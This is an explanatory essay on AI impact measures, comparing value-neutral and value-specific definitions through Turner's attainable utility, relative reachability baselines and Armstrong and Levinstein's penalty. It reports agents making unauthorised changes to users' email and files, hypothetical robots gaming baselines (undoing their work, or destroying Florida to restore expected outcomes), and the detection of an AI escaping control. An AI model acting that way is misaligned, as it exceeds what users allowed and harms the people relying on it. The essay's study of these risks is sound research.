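# Value-specific and objective impact of an AI agent's actions

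## What the question asks

In AI safety research, the impact of an agent's action is the size of the difference it makes. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a cleaning robot or a language model with access to somebody's email. An impact measure is a formula that gives the size of the difference as a number. Designers usually subtract this number from the agent's score, so that the agent does better by finishing its task with little disturbance to everything else. Researchers have proposed such measures since about 2015, but they still disagree about whether anybody can write one down without first deciding whose values count.

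### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the problem its standard illustration. Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the robot's path. If going straight is a second faster than going around the vase, the robot will probably go straight and knock it over.

The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases. But the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could identify and penalise every such disruption. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had described the same predicament with more powerful systems in mind. An instruction to make paperclips needs a clause against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, then others to protect their happiness and their freedom, and the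 clauses multiply as the AI becomes able to do more. They proposed to replace the clauses with a single term. The AI maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ is a penalty for having a large impact, and $\mu$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task.

$R$ is attractive because it might be much simpler than the list it replaces. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, suggests that "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas a list of bad effects has no such core because "bad" and "important" depend on human values in all their detail. A list also fails when the AI gains a new ability that lets it damage things nobody thought to list.

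Recent theory supports the pessimism about lists. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that a designer scores purely on outcomes. They prove that, under their conditions, specifying a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent requires a prohibitively large amount of information about what the designer wants. This result alone probably doesn't rule out impact penalties, because they assume that the designer's preferences are the only link between the agent's reward and the way the environment works. A penalty for departing from what would have happened anyway depends on the environment directly, so it seems to fall outside the theorem.

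Language-model agents now make changes that their users didn't ask for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark paper, reports on tests of 11 models, each given the same 201 ordinary tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In one task the user asks the model to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails from Alice have that subject. In another the user asks for a reply to a customer, and the model may also comment on an internal ticket that nobody mentioned. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Without the ambiguous requests, that 12.8% falls to 4.1%.

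The benchmark's designers could count these errors because they had listed, for each task, the changes the user had authorised. Apart from some bookkeeping, they counted every other change as damage. Writing such a list is feasible for three office tools but may not be for a whole computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses user reports about coding agents that harmed files, and 42% of the reports involve harm outside the project the agent was supposed to be working on. (These are complaints, so they give no rate of damage per task.) A list of permissions also only separates authorised changes from unauthorised ones, whereas an impact measure has to quantify how much an unauthorised change matters.

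### Two senses of "objective"

A measure of impact is value-neutral if a designer can compute it without information about what anyone in particular values. Value-specific impact, by contrast, is how much an event matters given one particular set of goals. People often call value-neutral measures "objective", but that word is ambiguous.

A fact can be objective because it refers to no agent, like the mass of the vase or the distance the robot pushed it. A fact about one agent can also be objective in the sense that it holds whatever that agent's goals are. For example, someone who breaks a leg will find nearly everything harder, whether they had planned to dance or deliver the post. The injury is still a setback only for them, and not for a stranger on another continent.

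In *Deducing Impact* (2019), the alignment researcher Alex Turner begins by observing that a traffic jam matters a lot to commuters who are late and to hardly anyone else. He uses "objective impact" in the second sense, for events that matter to an agent in a given position almost regardless of what it wants, and he calls the value-specific part "value impact".

Some hold that impact has meaning only relative to a set of values. Others hold that it is an amount of change in the world, which an observer could measure without mentioning any agent. Turner holds that there is a value-neutral kind of impact, which is change in an agent's power, meaning its ability to achieve goals in general.

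Naiff and Goel (2023) take the first position in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field. They observe that any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms and that most of the rearrangement is insignificant, so a meaningful definition of impact has to depend on the changes humans care about. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who designed one of the best-known impact measures, makes a weaker claim. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, she said that a measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. A well-defined measure can still permit the wrong actions. Her example, which she took from Armstrong and did not much like, is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if somebody needed that particular water, so the robot cannot tell whether it matters without knowing something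 about what people want.

Arbital's *Safe impact measure* presents the opposite intuition. It describes aliens whose minds work nothing like ours, trying to build an AI that avoids large effects. It is easy to picture them arriving at a measure that we would also accept as safe. "Impact on everything anybody cares about" is complicated, but it can never exceed "impact on everything", which might be simple. A designer could therefore limit impact on what people care about by capping impact on everything. Arbital offers this only as an intuition, and nobody has a formula for such a measure. A cap on everything may also be so tight that it forbids every useful plan.

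The main reason to keep an impact measure neutral, rather than let it use information about human preferences, is that the penalty is a safeguard in case the AI has learned the wrong values. If the penalty relies on those same learned values, it can fail along with them. Krakovna was less troubled by this. She thought a designer could put human preferences into the measure, for instance as weights on the options it tracks, and still gain something, because a separate low-impact term would make the AI's objective easier to inspect. She was unsure how much easier this would be than teaching the AI human values outright.

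Some researchers still hope that a neutral approach will work. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adopts the working hypothesis that a "completely goal-agnostic approach", based on how much people can influence their surroundings, is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful.

### States, rewards and baselines

The mathematics in this debate comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The definitions here follow *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018).

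A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. The state at time $t$ is $s_t \in S$, where $S$ is the set of all possible states. The agent's action at time $t$ is $a_t$. The current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. One action, the "noop", has the same effect as switching the agent off for a single step.

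A reward function $r(s, a)$ gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In this setting, a goal is a reward function. For example, "show the vase" could be a function that equals 1 when the vase goes on display and 0 at all other times.

The optimal value of a state is the most reward that an agent can expect to collect from there if it acts as well as possible:

$$V_r(s) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

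Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The quantity $V_r(s)$ is also called attainable utility. It describes how well an agent could do at a goal, whether or not the agent ever pursues it.

A baseline is the course of events with which one compares the agent's action. The most common choice is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start:

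$$s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$$

where $s_t^{(0)}$ is the state that the world reaches at time $t$ if the agent takes only noops. The designer also picks a deviation measure $d$, which says how far the actual state lies from the baseline, and the agent then receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

at each step, with $\beta$ playing the part of Armstrong and Levinstein's $\mu$. Krakovna and colleagues want $\beta$ to separate two cases. A robot that has to cross a room can walk round the vase at the cost of a few seconds, so the penalty should outweigh the gain from breaking it. A robot that has to make an omelette cannot avoid breaking eggs, and there the reward should outweigh the penalty.

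Choosing a baseline is difficult because a baseline can give the agent bad incentives. The simplest candidate is the agent's starting state, $s'_t = s_0$, but the agent is then penalized for every change, whoever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot in a sushi restaurant where a hungry customer is about to eat a dish from the conveyor belt. Measured against the starting state, the eaten dish is a loss, so the robot has a reason to take it away from the customer. The do-nothing baseline removes that incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can give the robot a reason to undo its own work. In a second example, a vase is heading for the end of the belt, where it will break, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so once the robot has collected its reward, it can reduce its penalty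 by putting the vase back on the belt.

To avoid this, the agent can compare the result of each step with what would have happened if it had done nothing for that step alone. It is then penalized only once for each change, although the designer has to project both courses of events forward to catch delayed damage. But doing nothing can be a poor standard of harmlessness. Naiff and Goel note that a self-driving car entering a bend would crash if it did nothing.

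These baselines are defined without reference to anyone's values, but the reasons for preferring one to another do depend on values. Taking the sushi, for example, is a fault only because the customer wants it. Still, most of the dispute over neutrality is about $d$, the choice of which differences to count and how much weight to give them.

A baseline also doesn't imply a judgement of good or bad. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that researchers in this literature use it as a reference point for measuring impact and restraining the agent, not for grading performance. A robot that departs from the baseline by mending a leaking roof has had an impact too.

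### A household with four goals

We can compare the measures using one small example. A household has four goals: to show a vase, build a chair, bake bread and paint a portrait. Each goal gives a reward of 1 on the day the household achieves it. If the household's robot waits, the household can achieve any one of the goals today, so each has an attainable value of 1. The robot has three options besides waiting.

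The agent can break the vase, which stops the household from displaying it but leaves the other goals unaffected. It can lock the storeroom, which holds the tools, the flour, the paints and the stand for the vase. A locksmith can come in a week, and with a discount factor of about 0.906 per day, that delay halves the value of every goal. Or it can scatter a load of gravel where nobody can reach it, which moves 1,000 objects but doesn't affect anything the household might do.

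| What the robot does | Show the vase | Build a chair | Bake bread | Paint a portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits (the baseline) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Breaks the vase | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Locks the storeroom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scatters the gravel (1,000 objects moved) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers measure what the household can attain, not how much it cares about each goal. The vase may have belonged to a grandmother and the bread may be a whim, or the family may live on the bread and keep the vase out of politeness. The robot doesn't know, and neither does its designer, who has to set the penalty before the robot arrives and has never met the family. Which of the three actions had the most impact?

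## Thought experiments: what agents with different values agree is a big deal

It would help the designer of the household's robot if some events mattered to people whatever they cared about. Turner looked for such events in *Value Impact* (2019), an early post in an illustrated series on impact measures. He asks readers to imagine three events and judge, from several points of view, how big a deal each one is.

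### Pebbles, Iniron and an asteroid

The first event happens on Pebblia, the planet of the Pebblehoarders, robots that morally value collections of pebbles. One day, all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which the Pebblehoarders consider worthless. (Turner adapted them from AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters and made them robots to emphasize how pointless the loss looks to a human.) In the second event, people on Earth learn that somebody is torturing humans on a distant planet called Iniron. In the third, an asteroid strikes Earth.

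The obsidian makes the universe feel dead and empty to a Pebblehoarder, while a human would worry, at most, about how it affected relations between the two species. The reactions reverse for Iniron. Humans want to help however far away they are, but the Pebblehoarder doesn't care because no pebbles are at stake, and even if it were on Iniron it would think only about its own concerns. The asteroid matters to both humans and Pebblehoarders if they are there, because it would kill them, and a Pebblehoarder can't hoard pebbles once it is dead.

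| Is it a big deal to... | a human at the scene? | a human far away? | a Pebblehoarder at the scene? | a Pebblehoarder far away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebbles turn to obsidian | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it values other collections as well as its own |
| Humans suffer torture on Iniron | Yes | Yes | Only if its own plans suffer | No |
| An asteroid strikes Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Turner goes through all four points of view only for the asteroid, but his descriptions settle most of the other cells.

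The table lets us vary values and location separately. If both agents are at the scene and only their values differ, they disagree about the pebbles and Iniron, which have value impact in Turner's terms, and agree about the asteroid, which has objective impact. If we keep the values fixed and change only the location, the Pebblehoarder loses everything to the asteroid when it is on Earth and nothing when it is at home, so even objective impact depends on where the agent is.

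A single event can have both kinds of impact. The human on Pebblia who hears about the asteroid is in no danger but grieves for Earth, which is value impact alone. The human on Earth has the same attachment and is also about to die, so they experience both. Turner writes this as a sum, "Impact = value impact + objective impact", and gives the example of a promotion, where the new position matters to someone who wanted it and the extra cash can serve many purposes. When a reader asked whether a pandemic that removed one of two equally likely plans would have personal impact but no objective impact, he replied that confinement has both, because it stops people from doing most things and also keeps them from their families.

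In the household, breaking the vase is like the obsidian because it ruins one goal and leaves the others alone. Locking the storeroom is like a mild asteroid. This comparison gives the designer a reason to worry about the storeroom without knowing anything about the family, but no reason to think the storeroom matters more to this family than the vase does.

Two kinds of agent are a small sample for conclusions about agents in general, so the argument depends on Turner's explanation of why they agree. In an interview with Filan (2021), he said that an agent's ability to do one thing often goes with its ability to do another. For example, "if you die, you can't do either", and an agent that becomes faster will probably get better at both. He added that in 2019 he had no formal account of why this happens.

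The reason is good, but it doesn't make the asteroid equally bad for everyone it kills. *Value Impact* distinguishes Pebblehoarders that care only about their own collections from those that care about the total number of pebbles. If one that cares about the total dies while visiting Earth, it loses only what it would still have added, because the existing pebbles are safe at home. It has the same reason to avoid the asteroid as a selfish Pebblehoarder, but it loses much less by dying. So agents with different goals can agree that an event is bad for them and still disagree about how bad it is, which an impact measure has to quantify.

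### Where "agents in general" begins

Readers of *Value Impact* questioned the word "objective" in the comments. One pointed out that cash would be useless on Pebblia if the local economy ran on swapping pebbles for pebbles. This reader argued that dying is bad for agents in general, but cash helps only agents who share a certain context. Turner agreed that the importance of resources is "highly context-dependent", because it comes from how they affect future possibilities. This reply is consistent with the definition, since objective impact was always relative to an agent's position. But "position" now has to include an economy, and therefore what other agents want, since cash is useful to a person with almost any goal only because shopkeepers want it.

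Another reader recalled that getting into a PhD program at the University of California, Berkeley, had felt like a big deal. Admission made it easier to learn about AI alignment and spend time with friends in the area, though both took further work. The reader didn't value admission for its own sake, and only the stipend would have been useful to just any agent. A simpler example of the same kind, the reader suggested, was a non-transferable \$100 voucher for GameStop, a chain of video-game shops.

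Cash and vouchers are both means, but they differ in how many goals they serve, so Turner's split is different from the familiar one between ends and means. This difference is a matter of degree, and a third reader asked how Turner would tell the two kinds of impact apart. Turner took this to mean where he would draw the line if an event could matter to 50% of agents, or 10%, or 0.01%. He declined to draw an exact line because he thought any natural event affects either a very low or a very high percentage of agents, so the answer "should be intuitively obvious most of the time". The exceptions he had in mind were contrived, such as a device that shuts down an agent only if the encoding of its goal starts with a 0.

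The voucher is an ordinary event, though, and the percentage of agents it affects is not obvious. It might help a large share of American teenagers, but it probably helps with very few of all the goals a mathematician could write down, and the same may be true of a driving licence or a library card. Calculating the percentage requires choosing which agents to count and how much weight to give each one. Deaths and asteroids affect nearly 100% of agents under most such choices, which is why they make persuasive examples. A robot in a house or an office will mostly cause middling events, for which the percentage depends on how the agents are chosen and weighted.

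Turner raised a related objection. An agent that thinks every outcome is equally good has no reason to mind the asteroid, so not every agent would consider the asteroid important. He replied that human values aren't like this and that nobody is likely to build such an agent, since it wouldn't do much. He also called such goals contrived in a technical sense, because they have little weight "under reasonable distributions in a reasonable formalization", and he asked readers to set them aside. It seems fair to ignore an agent that wants nothing. But the technical reply relies on the word "reasonable" to exclude goals that would be counterexamples, and a designer who calls a measure value-neutral would have to explain why one weighting of goals is more reasonable than another.

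One reader suggested that objective impact comes from convergent instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, which help with almost any final goal. Turner found it surprising that some impacts are objective, because people who work on AI alignment are used to hearing that no argument persuades every possible mind. His examples support the claim that something can matter to nearly every agent in a given position, though they support it more strongly for survival than for cash.

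### The alien planet and the taxi driver

Turner had split impact into two kinds and wanted one idea that covered both. In the next post, he added that impact is comparative. If the sun were about to explode, everyone would think it a very big deal. People who had grown up expecting the explosion would think it a very big deal to learn that it wasn't coming. We learn every day that the sun hasn't exploded and feel nothing, because we expected that. Turner then gave readers fifteen minutes to find one everyday sentence that explained all the examples.

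His own answer, in *Attainable Utility Theory* (2019), is that we judge impact by asking how something changes our ability to get what we want. He told a commenter that people feel impacted when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. This is attainable utility, as defined above, but with the person's own beliefs in place of the true state of the world. It covers both value impact, which changes how well one sort of agent can do, and objective impact, which changes how well nearly all agents can do. The Iniron case fits least well because the news changes little about what anyone on Earth can do, and this matters for the further claim that impact reduces to power.

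Commenters on *Attainable Utility Theory* looked for cases where something feels like a big impact but attainable utility doesn't change. One described an alien planet whose inhabitants' joy and suffering exactly cancel out by your own morality. You then learn that something vaporised the planet long ago. You could never have affected it, so the news changes neither how good you think the world is nor what you should do next. The commenter thought this would still feel like a big deal. On this view, the feeling is a proxy for effects on our values and on our ability to achieve them, and in contrived cases it can occur without any such effect.

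Turner answered that under those assumptions the news didn't feel at all impactful to him. It felt like learning a new fact, which he considered a different feeling.

A commenter called Slider proposed the taxi driver example. A customer gets into the taxi and announces an address. The driver has no preference among addresses, so the news is neither good nor bad, but it determines what the driver does for the next half hour. Slider thought "impact" was precisely the word for this, and that bad news has no impact if there is nothing to do differently. Slider also objected to the phrase "how well" because it implies that impact moves up or down a single scale, whereas "this is my life now" describes a change that may do neither.

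Turner replied that he was interested in the impact on the driver, while Slider was measuring the change in the driver's actions, or perhaps the surprise. He said that how much plans change was a valid question but not his subject.

In both exchanges, a commenter reports a feeling that the theory says shouldn't occur, and Turner responds that he means a different feeling. He acknowledged that a reader looking for edge cases would probably find them, because he could only indicate the emotion through examples and had no access to anyone else's. This is reasonable as a point about introspection, but it also means that a contrary report can't count against the theory, so it is hard to see how either side could win.

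Another reader said that the claim was hard to follow "without being tautological", and Turner agreed, "Well, the claim is tautological, after all!" If "a big deal to me" means "something that changes how well I can get what I want", then no event could be a counterexample, and the agreement of the Pebblehoarders, the humans and the commuters is not evidence for the claim.

Turner's defence was that a truism can still correct a mistake. He thought almost all earlier writing on impact had failed to acknowledge that we want an AI to leave us able to get what we want. Researchers would start from the vase and look for a way to stop a robot from breaking vases, or from changing too much in general. He cited a blog post on relative reachability, Krakovna's measure, that described a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment. Turner would instead describe it as an effect on what we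 can attain. Someone who accepts the truism will start by asking what the household can still do after the robot has acted, rather than by counting the objects that moved.

The concession doesn't weaken his claim that some events affect nearly every agent in a given position, which is a claim about the world that could have been false. If every gain for one goal had been a loss for another, there would be no objective impact. But the truism doesn't support value-neutral measures. The question "how does this change my ability to get what I want?" refers to a particular person's wants, so if it defines impact, impact is value-specific by definition. A measure can leave out those wants only where they make little difference to the answer.

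### The evidence of introspection

Turner based the descriptive claim on his own reactions and those of the people he asked. In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, he said that the intuitions had come across to "the 20 or so people" he had shown the first part of the series. He had also asked his friends strange questions. In his notes to *Value Impact*, he warned that some of the conclusions might hold only for people like him, and noted that some people have no mental imagery. He wrote that he was looking for an impact measure and that a discovery about all humans would just be a bonus.

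Yet when he finished the series in February 2020 and assigned probabilities to its main claims, he gave 95%, the highest figure on his list, to the claim that attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted. Part of his confidence came from a second piece of introspection, about how people's sense of what matters wavers when their beliefs about what the world is made of collapse.

The 95% figure looks too high for a claim about people in general. Twenty readers agreeing with an explanation after seeing it doesn't show that they would have reached it alone. The fifteen-minute exercise gives a rough idea of what readers come up with by themselves. Some proposed a large change in expected utility, which is close to Turner's answer. One gave his answer almost exactly, but admitted that reading his earlier paper might have spoiled the puzzle. Others proposed how surprising the event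 feels, or how differently one must now act to reach one's goals, which are the rival ideas behind the alien planet and taxi driver examples. The figure would be too low if the claim were a tautology, but a claim about human psychology needs to be tested on people who don't already know the theory.

One reader doubted that feelings were the right place to start. This reader suggested that a designer should collect situations in which an AI might do something undesirably drastic and look for what they have in common, rather than analyse the English word "impact". Turner said he had chosen his approach mostly for ease of explanation, and would have chosen another if people's intuitions about impact had turned out to be "garbage and misleading". He also thought that collecting test cases without knowing what one wants from them tends to mix up different worries about AI. A designer needs to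 know which changes harm people, and feelings are one fallible guide.

### What psychologists have found

Psychologists have studied the same connection between events and goals in appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person interprets an event, including whether it helps or hinders their goals. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion* gives nearly the same example as Turner: a traffic jam that angers only drivers in a hurry.

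The theory also predicts that the further an event leaves things from the state a person desires, the more intense the negative emotion will be, and *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions* reports that a number of studies support this. This prediction is probably the closest that psychology comes to Turner's claim. But appraisal theorists separate three things that Turner combines into one number, attainable utility. In the version that *Predictors of pre- and post-competition affective states in male martial artists* uses, the importance of the situation to a person's goals determines how strong the emotion is, the benefit or harm determines whether it is pleasant, and "coping potential" is whether the person can do anything about it. Many appraisal theorists add expectedness, which doesn't depend on goals, so somebody could be shaken by the end of an alien planet that made no difference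 to anything they wanted.

*Self-Regulation and Wellbeing When Facing a Blocked Parenthood Goal* systematically reviews seven studies of people who wanted children but faced an obstacle to having them, and pools the studies' correlations in a meta-analysis. People whose goal was more blocked had a more negative mood (correlation 0.33), and people who had taken up other life goals had a more positive mood (correlation 0.24). Turner's theory would predict both results, since the obstacle lowers what a person can attain and a new goal gives them something else they can attain.

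The support is weak, though. A correlation of 0.33 means that differences in blockage account for about 11% of the differences in mood, and mood is much broader than the sense that something is a big deal. The reviewers tested eight associations, and only these two were statistically significant. They rated four of the studies average and three poor. Low mood may also make a goal look blocked. *Associations Between Positive and Negative Affect and the Way People Perceive Their Health Goals* pools three studies and finds that people with more negative feelings tend to see their health goals as harder and less attainable, with effects ranging from negligible to nearly medium-sized (0.058 to 0.431 standard deviations).

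Research on teachers is also mixed. *Who Enjoys Teaching, and When?* finds that teachers enjoyed their work more with classes where they felt they were reaching goals such as motivated students and good discipline. The researchers expected the importance of each goal to explain much more of the enjoyment, but it mattered little. If feelings follow attainable utility, teachers should feel more strongly about success at goals they care about more.

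A video game experiment comes closer to Turner's distinction because it varied what was at stake separately from how much the player could do about it. In *Computational imaging during video game playing shows dynamic synchronization*, players met monsters that were good, bad or neutral for their goals, and could affect the outcome in some conditions but not in others. Afterwards they looked at screenshots and rated each situation on five-point scales. With good and bad monsters, players more often said they could change the outcome when they really could. With neutral monsters, they reported the least power, whether they had any or not. People seem to hardly notice an ability that serves none of their goals. If so, a measure that counts every ability equally will differ from what people feel, even if it is a good safeguard.

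All of this work depends on knowing somebody's goals. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review, criticises appraisal theory for defining "goal" too loosely and suggests replacing goals with rewards and punishers, meaning whatever an individual will work to get or to avoid. One of Turner's readers asked what "want" means, and he said he hadn't yet considered it at length. When he imagined losing his capacity to enjoy things, the loss seemed terrible but not the worst possible, because he also has preferences about the world.

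Psychologists already have a method that could test Turner's stories on people who have never heard of attainable utility. *Play-mirth theory*, a study of humour, used five stories with five versions of each, changing only the details that should alter the protagonist's appraisal of events. Participants rated how much joy, relief, mirth, sorrow or distress they thought the protagonist felt. An experimenter could adapt Turner's asteroid and obsidian stories, as well as the taxi driver story, in the same way, varying the protagonist's goals and distance from the event independently.

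## Counterexamples to measuring impact as change in the state of the world

Attainable utility always refers to somebody's goals. A designer who hopes to avoid this can measure the change in the world itself. The designer lists variables, such as the position of every object or the temperature of every room, and compares their values after the robot's action with their values in the baseline state. Naiff and Goel write each variable as a function $\phi_i$ that turns a state into a number, which gives one list for the whole state:

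$$\Phi(s) = (\phi_1(s), \phi_2(s), \dots, \phi_N(s))$$

The impact of an action is then the distance between $\Phi(s)$ and $\Phi(s')$, where $s$ is the state the action leads to and $s'$ is the baseline state. Proposals differ in the variables they use and in how they calculate the distance.

### Counting changed objects

The simplest distance is the number of variables that differ. With one variable per object in the household, breaking the vase and locking the storeroom each score 1, and scattering the gravel scores 1,000. Suppose the designer sets the penalty so that the robot will accept a ten-second delay to spare the vase. The robot will then accept a delay of almost three hours to avoid scattering the gravel, which affects none of the family's goals. It will accept only ten seconds to avoid locking the storeroom, which halves all four goals.

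The count also depends on what the designer treats as an object. A load of gravel could count as one object or as 1,000 stones. A finer description makes the problem worse. Arbital points out that twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that eventually nudge atoms on the other side of the galaxy, so at the finest level every action changes every variable. Every action then gets the same penalty, and the penalty doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. This failure might appear only after training, because an AI with a crude model of the world would predict that most of its actions leave most things unchanged, and it would behave cautiously until it learned more physics.

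A designer could instead add up how far each atom moves. Actions would then get different scores, but preventing damage would score the same as causing it. Catching a vase that is about to fall moves the world as far from the baseline as knocking over one that would have stayed put.

### A list of permitted changes

In 2018, Turner proposed a measure that treats the two directions differently. His agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one is, such as 0.9 for "vase" and 0.1 for "shards". The agent is penalized in proportion to how much its actions shift probability from one kind of object to another, unless that change is on a whitelist. The whitelist can permit "shards to vase" without permitting "vase to shards", and the agent can learn it from videos of acceptable changes. If the designer forgets to list a harmless change, the agent misses an opportunity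 but does no damage.

Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to five by five squares, where an agent earned its reward by reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects, while the agent with the whitelist broke almost none. When Turner made it harder for the whitelist agent to recognise objects, it failed to finish some levels, but never more than about ten. The test suited the method, though, because the only damage an agent could do was turn one kind of object into another.

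| What the robot does | Objects changed | Objects that become a different kind of thing | Attainable value lost, summed over the four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Locks the storeroom | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Scatters the gravel | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The whitelist correctly gives no penalty for moving the gravel, because a stone is still a stone after the robot has moved it. But it also gives no penalty for locking the storeroom, the action that harms the family most, because a locked storeroom is still a storeroom. Turner noticed at the time that a strong magnet can similarly wipe a hard drive without turning it into a different kind of object. A year later, in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), he gave himself three minutes to think of cases that a rule about object identities would get wrong. His list included losing your keys, being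 stuck in a locked room and losing your sight.

The whitelist is also less neutral than the count of objects. A robot that makes omelettes needs permission to break eggs, and someone has to decide to allow that but forbid breaking vases.

### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein define the penalty $R$ in their formula $U = u - \mu R$ differently. They describe the world with a huge number of coarse variables and consider how much the AI changes the probabilities of each variable's possible values. Armstrong sketched the idea in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where his variables included the GDP of every country, the amount of pesticide used on strawberries and the number of funny cat pictures that people view each minute.

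In the paper, the AI switches on when a signal arrives through a wire, and there is a tiny chance that something will interrupt the signal. $X$ stands for the signal arriving and $\neg X$ for it failing to arrive. For any possible world $w$, $V_w$ is the list of values that the coarse variables take in that world. The penalty is

$$R = \max_{w} \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

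where the AI estimates the probabilities itself. It looks for the combination of values whose probability depends most on whether the AI is on, and that difference is its impact. (Armstrong and Levinstein also consider asking whether anyone could later detect that the AI had been active.)

Their sample variables are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. These matter little in themselves, but the hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of the variables, if there are millions or billions of them and they are diverse enough. The designer has to leave out variables that depend too directly on whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity consumption. The definitions needn't be exact, so "closing numbers" can mean whatever comes out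 of a particular wire, even in worlds that have no stock exchange.

The maximum in the formula seems a poor choice with so many variables. Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to end up in any of a billion combinations of values, and with the AI in any of a different billion. The two sets of outcomes don't overlap, yet no single combination has changed in probability by more than one in a billion, so $R$ is almost zero. Adding up all the differences, as Armstrong's earlier post did, would give the highest possible score. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that "softer" versions of the formula could work.

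Coarse variables solve the gravel problem, but they do so because whoever chose them knew that nobody cares about individual stones. A sensible list of variables would have one entry for the whole load, or none, so the gravel would no longer score 1,000.

### The butterfly and the hurricane

A butterfly that flaps its wings may change the weather everywhere a year later. When Filan interviewed Krakovna, he asked how a neutral measure could distinguish the butterfly from a person who deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city, since both change the weather and we simply care more about one case. Arbital adds that if the butterfly effect means any action will move every air molecule in the atmosphere, the AI may as well move them to where it wants them.

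Armstrong and Levinstein give a counterexample to the assumption that impact is the distance between what happens and what would have happened otherwise. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins. The breakfast changed the result, but Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities instead, and the probability of Alice winning was the same whichever breakfast the AI made, because it couldn't have predicted the effect. If it had known what apricots would do, the probability would have depended on the breakfast and the penalty would have applied.

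Yudkowsky wasn't convinced. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he imagined asking an AI a yes-or-no question. The answer makes you sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this and destroys Florida itself, to put the world back on course. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the AI would hardly ever be in a position to realise it. He suggested thinking of a hurricane as something that happens only if an odd number of independent events occur, with the sneeze as one of them. The sneeze then always decides whether there is a hurricane, but it changes the probability of one by only

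$$\prod_{i} \left| 1 - 2p_i \right|$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each of the other events. If even one of them is a fair coin toss, the product is zero. If the AI can predict each of 1,000 other events with 99% confidence, the product is $0.98^{1000}$, or about two in a billion.

Christiano's argument works for sneezes, but some remote effects are predictable. Another commenter described an answer that amounts to the proof of a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. An AI that foresees this has a reason to interfere with the consequences of its answer. Christiano argued that the AI wouldn't interfere drastically because it can always do nothing instead. If the task is worth at most 1 point, the AI won't take an action with a penalty above 1, so the designer needs a penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for anything drastic.

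Using probabilities also means the AI isn't penalized for harm it can't foresee. Arbital asks whether it would then be acceptable to release a poison as long as you don't know who will be hurt. The answer depends on which variables are measured. If each person's health is a separate variable, the poison may barely change each probability. But if the total number of people who fall ill is a variable, the AI can predict a large change. A designer would include that total because people care about illness.

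### Venus, the planets and the stars

To combine variables into one distance, the designer has to weight them, because variables such as temperature and a stock index have no common unit. Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, asks how much weight the average surface temperature of Venus should get. Suppose it rises by one degree while an AI is looking for a cure for cancer. A designer worried about harmful side effects would gladly accept this in exchange for the cure, so the variable should have very little weight. A designer worried about the AI escaping control would be horrified, because only an immensely powerful AI could affect something so massive and distant. For detecting such an escape, Armstrong thinks the temperature of Venus is likely to matter much more than anything on Earth.

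The Venus example is therefore evidence against the idea that a change in state has a single size. The two designers agree about the thermometer reading, but one is estimating harm and the other is looking for signs of power. The second designer needs to know only what is hard to do, not what anyone values, so a measure of state change might still be value-neutral if it is meant to detect power.

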